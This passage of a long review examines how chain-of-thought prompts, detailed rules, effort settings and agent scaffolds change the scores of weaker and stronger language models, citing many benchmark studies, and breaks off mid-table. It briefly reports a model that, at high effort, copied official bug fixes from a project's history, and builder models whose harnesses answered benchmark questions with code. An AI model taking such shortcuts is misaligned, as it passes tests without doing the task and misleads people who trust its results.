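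Step-by-step requests also took 35–600% longer than direct ones for non-reasoning models (5 to 15 seconds) and 20–80% longer for reasoning models (10 to 20 seconds). Reasoning models gained a few points at best, which doesn't justify the delay in most applications.

A larger experiment the next year found the same division. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets. "Let me think step by step" added an average of 4.41 points for eight models that ran without built-in reasoning. For four that reasoned natively, no technique differed from a direct prompt by more than 0.51 points. The native reasoners included a model with only 8 billion parameters, while the first group included models many times larger. Training in reasoning therefore probably made the instruction redundant, and although capable models now usually have that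 training, small ones can have it too.

### What "without the instruction" means

Meincke and colleagues found that many models reasoned without being told to, even outside a reasoning mode, so asking them to think step by step changed little. Some of the measured gain arose because the comparison prompt, which asked for a direct answer, lowered the models' performance.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. They found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition. They therefore used two baselines. The first asked the model for only the final answer, and the second forced it to answer immediately by writing the opening of the answer into its reply and limiting the rest to 16 tokens.

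The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On a set of competition math problems, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The model had given long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. If long answers score like step-by-step answers and short ones like forced answers, then

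gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

where w is the share of requested answers that run long. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that they observed.

The choice of baseline also changes how the gain appears to vary with capability. Ariel and colleagues compared 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters and estimated how much the gain rose for each extra point of baseline accuracy.

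| Test | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math (MATH-500) | +0.03 | +1.07 |
| Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) | +0.33 | +0.82 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | −0.32 | +0.34 |

On GSM8K, stronger models gain less from chain-of-thought when measured against the requested baseline, but more when measured against the forced baseline. They still benefit more from writing out their reasoning, as they did in 2022, but benefit less from being told to because they often do it already. The requested baseline is more relevant to someone deciding what to put in a prompt, since nobody normally cuts a model off after 16 tokens.

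Some recent models still benefit from being told to think step by step. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts, found that a step-by-step prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on multiple-choice questions from 67.2% to 75.9% but lowered the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 62.8% to 54.6%. Both models improved when they had to write the answer themselves. With the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on multiple choice and worse on written answers. The effect depended on the model and the answer format, a pattern that a general decline in the prompt's value would not produce.

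### Worked examples

In 2022, worked examples were more effective than the instruction "Let's think step by step". The large GPT-3 model that Kojima and colleagues tested scored 93.0% on MultiArith with eight examples and 78.7% with the instruction alone. By 2025, worked examples no longer had this advantage for many models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B did best with no examples. Examples still helped the weaker Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B.

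This is the nearest parallel to the finding that worked examples help human novices but hinder experts. But model size does not explain the difference, because the older models that needed the examples were larger than the newer ones that didn't. The paper's hypothesis is that newer models learned these reasoning patterns during training and now use examples mainly as a guide to format.

Examples can lower accuracy because models follow them. Ariel and colleagues gave models five GSM8K problems with answers but no working. This lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average compared with simply requesting an answer. Compared with forced answers, where the models could not reason in either condition, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples had cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. This large behavioural shift made the performance gain negative, because the models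 copied the brief format and gave up the reasoning that had been helping them.

Preet and colleagues had models write their own examples by inventing and solving related questions first. This technique helped models without built-in reasoning the most, with a gain of 4.69 points, but made no significant difference for models with it.

### Tasks on which reasoning hurts

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. Describing a face, for instance, can make it harder to recognize later. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such tasks for models and found that chain-of-thought substantially reduced performance on three of them.

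In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar and had to judge whether a new string followed the same grammar. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 87.5% without written reasoning and 64.4% with it. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning, but these are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In another task, matching faces, all six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse with written reasoning, though one drop was not statistically significant.

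In the third task, which shows the problem most clearly, a model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o learned all ten labels in 2.9 passes on average without written reasoning. With written reasoning it needed 12.5 and often never finished, stalling at about eight correct labels, the score it would get by following the 80% feature and ignoring the exceptions.

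On the other three tasks, the human pattern did not carry over reliably to models. Explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true makes people worse at spotting the contradiction, but it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest that models, unlike the human participants, have learned formal logic from their training data. A long list of features overwhelms people's memory when they choose the best of four apartments, but a model can reread the list, and most models chose better with reasoning. On a task about tilting glasses of water, reasoning made no significant difference.

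Stronger models lost more points on the grammar task, as expertise reversal would predict. Llama 3.1 70B dropped 8.8 points and the 8B version only 2.0. But the 8B model started at 53.5%, barely above chance. As a share of each model's margin over guessing, the losses were almost identical, at 55% and 56%. Task type explains these results better than capability does. Liu and colleagues also chose tasks where they expected harm, so the results are weak evidence of how common such harm is.

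Newer models show similar differences between tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions where the model's immediate answer was right. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that more reasoning raised the accuracy of the small open model gpt-oss-20B from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of reasoning puzzles that people found hardest, but gave no such advantage on the easiest. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer deliberation is associated with failure on tasks about what other people believe. This could be because models deliberate longer over harder questions, but limiting thinking tokens also reduced the problem.

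### From a sentence to a setting

Many developers now offer a separate control for reasoning, usually called effort, with levels such as low, medium and high. It can make far more difference than "think step by step" did. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, four of them on the levels below, using the same GPQA Diamond questions as the Wharton report.

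| Model | Reasoning off | Highest level tested | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 64.0% | 90.0% | 26.0 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 72.6% | 89.8% | 17.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.4% | 93.1% | 10.7 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 90.0% | 8.2 | 45% |

For comparison, "think step by step" changed the average accuracy of the three reasoning models Wharton tested by about 3 points in either direction. The gain from the setting is smaller for models that start with higher accuracy, but among the three GPT models, much of that difference disappears when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed.

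Most of the benefit comes from turning reasoning on. Preet and colleagues found that turning it on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the token budget eightfold added another 0.48 to 2.10 points, partly because the models left most of the larger budget unused.

Higher effort levels do not always help. On the physical-reasoning questions of *CaveBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 21.5% at medium to 8.0% at high. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests work with company data, found that GPT-6 Astra's score rose with each level, from 33.3 to 51.8, but several other models scored lower at high effort than at medium. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), where agents debug neural networks, Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 25% at the top level. Claude Opus 5.5's scores at low, high and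 top effort were within two points of each other. Some of these drops are probably noise, since agent experiments are expensive and researchers run few trials.

The gain from extra effort also shows no clear trend with capability. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found that extra effort added 7.3 points for the weak GPT-5 Nano and 0.6 for GPT-5.5, which already scored 95.0% at the lowest effort level. But on *Argo-Bench*, a much stronger model gained 18.5 points on tasks it still mostly failed. Extra effort seems to help when a model has room to improve and the task benefits from reasoning.

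The effort setting can change how a model works, as well as how long it works. In one of Sun and colleagues' coding tests, the project's history contained the official fix for each bug. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A user who raised the effort setting to get more careful engineering would also have got more copying of existing fixes.

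Control over the amount of reasoning has therefore partly moved from the wording of the prompt to a parameter, though the two are not always separate. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, so for those models the setting is part of the prompt. Sun and colleagues note that other developers limit reasoning by interrupting it or train models with penalties for length. A level called "high" may mean different things from one developer to another.

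An effort level specifies how much to reason but not how. In the vehicle task, a general request to think step by step made performance worse, but the harm went away once Liu and colleagues explicitly told the models to match license plates. So instructions about method may still be useful even as "think step by step" becomes less so, particularly when the writer knows something about the task that the model would otherwise overlook.

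It has become harder for users to stop a model from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off. Telling a model not to reason is also unreliable. When they told their 29 open-weight models not to show any working under any circumstances, the models still gave long answers about a third of the time on GSM8K, and most long answers on that test contained reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also describes models that disregard instructions to answer directly. The small performance gain from "think step by step" neither predicts nor explains these failures to comply.

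## Detailed rules that helped one model and hurt its successor

Unlike "Think step by step," which leaves the method to the model, detailed rules can dictate the method and restrict what knowledge the model uses and how it interprets the question, so they can do harm in more ways. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) reported that one set of detailed rules was the best of three prompts for GPT-4o but worse than a simple step-by-step request for GPT-5. Khan called this the "Prompting Inversion" and compared it to how human experts perform worse when they have to follow explicit procedures.

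### Three prompts for school arithmetic

Khan used the GSM8K math problems. The first prompt was the question alone. The second asked the model to think step by step and then state its answer clearly. The third cast the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and added four rules:

1. Use only the numbers and relationships given in the problem.
2. Do not use common sense or outside knowledge. If the problem mentions cookies, for instance, the model may assume that they can be counted but not that they can be eaten.
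3. Show every step of the arithmetic.
4. Write the answer after the words "Final Answer:".

Khan ran each prompt once on 100 problems with each of three OpenAI models, then repeated the GPT-5 test on 1,317 problems.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini (100) | GPT-4o (100) | GPT-5 (100) | GPT-5 (1,317) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
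| Rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

Compared with asking the question alone, the rules removed 50% of GPT-4o-mini's errors, 75% of GPT-4o's and, on the larger test, none of GPT-5's. The step-by-step prompt removed 36%, 42% and 39% respectively, so its benefit by this measure hardly changed.

GPT-5 solved fewer problems with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt, but it solved 1,238 both with the rules and with no instruction. The performance gain from the rules therefore fell to zero, whereas in a full expertise reversal it would have become negative. Some rules may still have done harm. The third rule asks for written steps, which helped GPT-5 when Khan requested them alone, so the other rules could have cancelled that benefit. Testing the rules one at a time would have settled this, but Khan did not do so.

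### One problem where the rules helped and one where they hurt

In the first problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. She invites 16 people, and each bag costs $2. The right answer is 0.75 × 16 = 12 bags, or $24. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o worked out that 12 guests would attend and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave 9 bags, or $18. With the rules, it took "per invited guest" literally and answered $24.

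In the second, a $40 shirt is 25% off, with an additional 10% off the sale price. The first discount brings the price to $30 and the second to $27. GPT-5 answered $27 with the step-by-step prompt, but with the rules it stopped at $30. It reasoned that it could use only the numbers given, and that the problem did not state the sale price as a number, although it had just calculated that price.

Khan's other examples from GPT-4o are less convincing. In one, about a runner's weekly sprints, the step-by-step answer was correct despite some odd reasoning. In another, both prompts produced the right answer. A third asks for the next term in 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and contradicts itself, because the differences between terms (1, 2, 3 and 4) lead to 17 but the problem also states a rule that gives 18. Khan accepted only 18, so GPT-4o's step-by-step answer of 17 counted as wrong and its answer under the rules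 as correct. If Khan had accepted only 17, the step-by-step prompt would have scored 94% and the rules 96%, half the reported gap.

Khan also sorted the errors on the 100-problem sample by type. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o made five errors by misreading a question or bringing in irrelevant knowledge. With the rules, it made none of these, but it made two errors by being too literal or restrictive. GPT-5 made no misreading errors with the step-by-step prompt, and with the rules it made three errors by being too literal or restrictive. On these small counts, the effect of the rules worsened mostly because GPT-5 didn't make the errors they had prevented in GPT-4o, while the harm they caused barely grew.

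### How much the scores can support

The rules' advantage over the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o amounts to four problems. Only problems that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with the other help to separate the two prompts. If the prompts were equally good, each such problem would be like a coin toss. The chance that four tosses would all come out the same way is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

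which is too high to rule out luck by the usual standard of 0.05. Even this is the most favorable case. If the two errors of literalness were on problems that GPT-4o had solved with the step-by-step prompt, the split would be six to two and p would be 0.29. The rules' nine-problem lead over the question alone is firmer, with a p-value that could be as low as 0.004.

On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with the step-by-step prompt. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since p is at most about 0.008 however much the two sets of errors overlap. However, Khan's explanation for it rests on the three errors in the smaller sample. Each prompt was run only once, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 would make the same mistakes again, or would sometimes make them without the rules.

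The scoring may have favored the rules. Khan's program looked first for a number after "Final Answer:", and only the third prompt required that phrase. If the program found neither that phrase nor a boxed answer, it took the last number in the response, so it would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. This could have inflated the rules' lead on GPT-4o, but it is less likely to explain why they trailed on GPT-5.

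GSM8K also has too many flawed questions to measure small differences near its ceiling. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) put the share of flawed questions at 5%. In a sample of 300 questions, they discarded 26 (about 9%) as badly written, including one in which ten stalls of cows become twenty halfway through. Even 5% is larger than both the 2.36-point gap and GPT-5's error rate with the step-by-step prompt.

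Ambiguous wording is a particular problem for Khan's comparison because the rules change how a model interprets a question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found through expert review that such wording was one of the main types of error in GSM8K. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a question about "twice the cost" whose official answer depends on a less natural reading than the one 107 of 134 models used. A prompt can raise or lower a model's score on such questions without changing its arithmetic ability.

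It is also unclear which model Khan tested. Khan gives the identifier as gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, but OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers on August 7, 2025, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5*, lists only a snapshot with that release date. Khan also reports setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero throughout. An error message that a user posted in the developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* indicates that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1. These discrepancies may be reporting mistakes, but they make the result harder to reproduce.

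### Obeying a rule too literally

If Khan's explanation is right, GPT-5 lost points because it followed the rules. The second rule forbade common sense, which readers need to understand ordinary sentences. One problem states that Sarah sold lemonade at $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the rules, GPT-5 replied that this might mean the same price per cup or the same total takings, and declined to answer. GPT-5 may therefore have followed the prompt closely even though its performance fell. Khan did not measure compliance separately, so the study cannot show whether GPT-5 followed the rules more closely than GPT-4o did.

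OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-5 may follow instructions more reliably than GPT-4.1. On COLLIE, which checks whether a text meets a list of constraints, OpenAI reports 99.0% for GPT-5 and 65.8% for GPT-4.1. On an internal test of difficult instructions from developers, GPT-5 scored 64.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 49.1%. A model that follows good instructions more reliably will probably follow bad ones more reliably too, which makes a careless rule more harmful.

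Stronger models can also gain more from a well-chosen instruction. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on repairing software, it added a short prompt that emphasized checking solutions thoroughly. The same prompt did not help o3, the company's earlier reasoning model. Khan suggests allowing common sense unless it conflicts with the problem, instead of banning it, but did not test this version. It would be worth testing, because a milder rule might prevent the gift-bag mistake without causing the discount mistake.

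Instructions can also backfire on models below the frontier. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) studied a system that writes bids with a less advanced model. A note about removing an item named it five times, and the model responded by writing that its proposal did not require the item, which raised a question the client had never asked. The paper cites Khan's result to predict that its own four-turn scaffold would make a frontier model perform worse.

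### Two models that needed different scaffolds

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) found a clearer difference between two models, on a task where neither was close to the maximum score. The study used the economist Harold Hotelling's model of competition, in which rival firms choose where to locate and what to charge. In one version, two cafés compete for tourists spread evenly across a seaside district. If the inconvenience of walking rises with the square of the distance, the cafés do better far apart, where they compete less on price, even though moving to the middle seems like common sense.

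Singh gave eight such questions to GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason by default, and GPT-5-mini, which does. Each model answered every question nine times without a scaffold and nine times with each of four scaffolds. GPT-5.2 graded the 720 answers from 0 to 10 and gave the same score as a human on 176 of the 180 answers that both graded. The table gives the average change from the unscaffolded score.

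| Scaffold | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| State an analytical framework and commit to it | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Find and resolve contradictions in the reasoning | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| State principles, then make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against the conclusions, then defend or revise them | −0.57 | −1.47 |

Committing to a framework helped the older model and hurt GPT-5-mini, while working in three phases did the opposite. If stronger models simply needed less structure, the three-phase scaffold should have hurt GPT-5-mini too. Without a scaffold, the two models' average scores were close, at 6.25 and 6.55. The scaffolds' different effects therefore have more to do with how OpenAI trained the models than with how well they could already do the task.

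The differences between the models were statistically significant for both scaffolds (p = 0.040 for commitment and p = 0.002 for the three phases), but this does not establish that each scaffold helped one of the models. GPT-5-mini's gain of 0.31 with the three-phase scaffold could be noise, since a t-test on its eight question-level changes gives p of about 0.11. The evidence of harm to GPT-4.1-mini is stronger, because its score fell on all eight questions.

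Singh concludes that a scaffold should supply what a model lacks and not duplicate what it already does, but this rule is easier to apply after seeing the results. A reasoning model already works in stages, so one might have expected the three-phase scaffold to be the redundant one. The fourth scaffold, which asked for counterarguments, suggests a simpler mechanism. It did the most damage on questions where a model had been scoring well, because it gave the model reasons to abandon a good answer, and a model that is more often right has more good answers to abandon.

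### Moving prompts between a weak and a strong model

Khan and Singh gave every model the same prompts. In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) used an automated process to tailor prompts to one model, then used them on another. The task was to tutor a frustrated student. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed changes to the prompts, and the process kept those that raised a score for how well the tutor adapted and how far the student's understanding progressed.

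The two tutors were Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that can run on a personal computer, and the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen's best prompts added about 300 lines, including a procedure for offering the student specific diagnostic questions. Haiku's added about 60, mainly a reminder to track changes in the student's state.

| Tutor | Original prompts | Prompts tuned for Qwen | Prompts tuned for Haiku |
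|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35.0 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 95.0 |

The long prompts more than doubled Qwen's score but lowered Haiku's by 27.8 points. Haiku's short prompts helped both models. The tuning process's first three attempts to improve Haiku also added strict rules and lowered its score, to between 73 and 85. The process succeeded only after a person told it to be more dramatic and to provoke the student.

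This is the most striking of the three reversals, but the evidence for it is thin, with only one teaching scenario and three runs for each transferred prompt. The tuning process scored each version on a single run and kept the best, which tends to select lucky runs and so inflate the tuned prompts' scores. The students, tutors and judge were all language models, so the scores do not measure how much a person would have learned from either tutor. Tuning also changed the simulated student's instructions, which may explain some of Haiku's loss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the companion paper that contains these results.

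Prompt length is an unlikely cause, because in the same project one long prompt seems to have hurt Haiku and another helped it. In an earlier pilot, Haiku scored 6.8 points higher with a basic 35-line prompt than with a detailed 344-line one on teaching methods. But in a larger experiment with a single-agent tutor, a prompt of about 5,100 tokens, which told the tutor to treat the student as an independent thinker, raised Haiku's score from 52.9 to 80.2. The same prompt raised the score of Gemini Flash 3.0, a weaker model, from 22.4 to 57.7. The scoring criteria probably enlarged both gains, because they rewarded the kind of tutoring that this prompt described.

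### A word limit that helped large models most

Some restrictions appear to help stronger models more. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because their answers were too long, so the next experiment gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models with a length limit, such as 50 words for a math problem or one sentence of explanation for a multiple-choice question.

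The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. On GSM8K, the small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7. The large models also overtook the small ones on science and technology questions, but those groups had only 13 and 11 problems. In reading comprehension, where an answer may depend on combining several sentences, the small models' lead grew slightly.

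The limit also shortened the large models' answers more, by 60% (from a median of 197 tokens to 78) compared with 15% for the small models, partly because the large models had written more to begin with. The large models did not always comply fully. Another prompt called for the answer alone, with no explanation, but they still wrote a median of 57 tokens, far more than a letter or a number requires. Their accuracy under that prompt was 61.7%, which suggests that a little reasoning was better than none.

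Hakim attributes the long answers to training in which human raters reward thoroughness, a habit that larger models may learn more fully. If so, the word limit helped larger models most because it corrected a fault that had grown with capability. Khan's rules, by contrast, guarded against misreadings that GPT-5 no longer made.

The size of Hakim's effect is less certain, because the problems were ones that large models had tended to get wrong and small models right. Almost any prompt change that altered some answers would therefore be likely to raise the large models' scores and lower the small models' scores. The short multiple-choice prompt also asked for the letter of the answer, which the scoring program needed but the original prompt had not requested. A further test could use the other 1,370 problems and compare the word-limited prompt with one that asks for the same answer format without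 limiting length. This would show how much of the gain came from brevity.

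## Agent scaffolds around weak and strong models

Khan's rules and Hakim's word limit each shaped a single answer. For longer tasks, developers put a model inside an agent scaffold, or harness, the set of prompts, tools, routing and code that lets it act over many steps. A coding agent, for example, needs a program that sends the model the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and decides when to stop. The model reads some of the scaffold as text, but the rest is software that works regardless of how well the model follows instructions. A scaffold can therefore raise a score even if its text doesn't influence the model.

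The results of two 2026 experiments seem to conflict on which models depend most on their scaffolds. In one, the largest effect was on a frontier model. In the other, scaffolds helped a weak model more than twice as much as they helped a stronger one.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The test used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Three of the models came from Anthropic's Claude family (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from least to most capable), and the others were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds:

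- **ReAct** is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it has an answer.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater** gives the same model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the planner revises the plan.
- **Planner-then-executor** has two phases. The model writes a detailed plan without access to tools, and a fresh prompt then tells it to carry out the plan.

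Before collecting data, Starace registered the prediction that the three frontier models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than the other two. The measure was the scaffold gap, calculated separately for each model and level:

gap = accuracy with the best scaffold − accuracy with the worst scaffold

Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The main analysis counted the unfinished runs as wrong, and a second analysis left out 314 runs that a software defect had spoiled. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

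| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, defect removed | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, defect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The Level 1 results fit the prediction. Haiku had the largest gap, and with the spoiled runs excluded, the gap shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. At Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap in the experiment, 28 points, after the same exclusion. A regression across both levels confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction, so Starace rejected the prediction.

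The gap can't be negative, so even three identical scaffolds would produce a positive gap by chance. For GPT-5.5, no difference between any two scaffolds was statistically significant at either level, so its gaps of 4 and 6 points may be noise.

The gap also does not show whether a scaffold helped or hurt. Haiku's Level 1 gap arose because it scored 45.9% with both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater but only 22.6% with planner-then-executor. Opus's Level 2 gap arose because it did badly with ReAct and well with both planning scaffolds. Committing to a plan in advance halved the weakest model's score on the easier questions, while stronger models handled it or benefited. This is the opposite of what expertise reversal would predict, and is more like the early chain-of-thought experiments, in which small models could not write steps good enough to help them.

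### What produced Opus's 28 points

The software defect involved fetching web pages. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that Starace's software did not recognize, which ended the affected runs. All 314 spoiled runs used one of the two planning scaffolds. At Level 2, the defect affected 43 of Opus's 258 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater and none with ReAct.

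Counting those 43 runs as wrong penalizes the scaffold for a software fault. But excluding them could overstate its performance, because the error tended to occur in long runs, after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the working history, and long runs probably involve harder questions. Without the error, Planner-Actor-Rater's lead over ReAct would range from 14 points, if Opus failed all 43, to 31 points, if it answered them all correctly. The figure of 28 assumes that Opus would have done about as well on those runs as on the others.

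A more serious problem is that the scaffolds did not all have the same tools. ReAct kept the standard setup, with a web browser that the model had to navigate. The two planning scaffolds had a search tool instead, along with a text editor. Opus's 28-point difference between Planner-Actor-Rater and ReAct therefore combines the effects of the scaffold's structure and its tools. Starace acknowledges this and calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one. The table shows that comparison without the spoiled runs. A positive number means Planner-Actor-Rater did better.

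| Model | Level 1 difference (points) | Level 2 difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +25.0 | +26.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | −2.9 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.3 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 | −4.3 |

With the same tools, Haiku, the weakest model, was by far the most sensitive at both levels, and Opus barely changed. Including the spoiled runs makes little difference, with Haiku's differences becoming 23 and 20 points and Opus's 6 and 4. The original prediction therefore seems better supported here than in the headline result, although Gemini was more sensitive than Sonnet at Level 2. The comparison covers only two ways of organizing the work, and a third might have affected Opus more.

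Haiku may have done better with Planner-Actor-Rater because it could revise a bad plan. The rater may also have caught badly formatted answers, since it was prompted to check the format and GAIA's automatic scorer does not use a model to interpret answers. Starace did not test the rater's two jobs separately.

The registered plan also called for the models' reasoning modes to be on, but Starace left them off to control costs. This applied to all the scaffolds, so it does not directly favor any of them. However, a planning prompt makes a model write out reasoning that it might produce by itself with its reasoning mode on. "Think step by step" adds little for models that already reason, so the planning scaffolds might also add less with reasoning on.

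### Strong models that build harnesses for weaker ones

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one model, such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, built a harness for a weaker target model to work in. The builder received instructions, a program for calling the target and 195 sample questions with answers. It could write any combination of prompts and code, test it on the samples and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions.

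The questions came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. In BigToM, for example, something changes during a story, and the right answer depends on whether a character saw the change.

GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the four benchmarks without a harness. All 57 harnesses that builder models made for it raised this score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% in the best run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a harness, so a good harness improved the score more than switching to the larger model did. A harness designed by people raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 93.9%, slightly above the best automatic one. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own harnesses, its score rose by 17 to 22 points.

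Qian and colleagues tested whether the target model mattered by having five builders make harnesses for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash, three times each, in the same coding environment.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.4-mini with harness | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | Gemini-3.5-flash with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
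| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |
| Average | 48.8% | 75.0% | 76.1% | 87.1% |

The harnesses raised the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, by 26.2 points and the stronger one, Gemini, by 11.0. GPT-5.4-mini gained more with all five builders. But the harnesses removed similar shares of the two models' errors, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini, so most of the difference in points reflects how many errors each model started with. On BigToM, where the two models started almost level, Gemini gained slightly more. That benchmark accounts for 96% of Gemini's average gain.

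Harnesses sometimes lowered the score of the stronger model, Gemini. Five builders and four benchmarks gave 20 cases for each target model. GPT-5.4-mini never fell below its unaided score, while Gemini did in 9 cases, including at least one with every builder. The losses were concentrated on benchmarks where Gemini was already strong, averaging about 4 points on Hi-ToM and 2 on MuMA-ToM.

The harnesses may be answering many of the questions themselves, which would be a simpler explanation for this pattern than expertise reversal. If a harness contained a program that answered every question with 80% accuracy, a model that scores 50% alone would appear to gain 30 points from it, and one that scores 90% would appear to lose 10, though neither model had answered anything. On Hi-ToM, the two targets started 25 points apart and ended 4 apart, which is what we would expect if the harnesses produced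 many of the answers.

The same problem affects what Qian and colleagues call a "headroom law", a correlation of 0.75 between a model's headroom on a benchmark and its gain from a harness. Both quantities depend on the unaided score, so some correlation would appear even if the final score were unrelated to the target.

### How much the weaker model still did

For 18 of the GPT-5.4-mini harnesses, Qian and colleagues could trace whether each answer came from code or fixed rules, or from the model. The share from code or rules had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy. That share averaged about 94% on BigToM, 51% on Hi-ToM, 44% on MMToM-QA and 36% on MuMA-ToM, where free-form dialogue is harder to reduce to rules.

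One harness built by Opus 4.7 answered every question with code and scored 87.9%. In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions. These harnesses are more accurately described as programs that use patterns the builder found in the benchmarks. Qian and colleagues instead describe their results as a transfer of capability to the weaker model and say that harnesses reduce its cognitive load. But the code left GPT-5.4-mini little or nothing to do, so the gains are not evidence that it was easy to steer with text.

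The researchers also recorded which techniques each of the 57 harnesses used and compared the average accuracy of harnesses with and without them.

| Technique | Harnesses that used it | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
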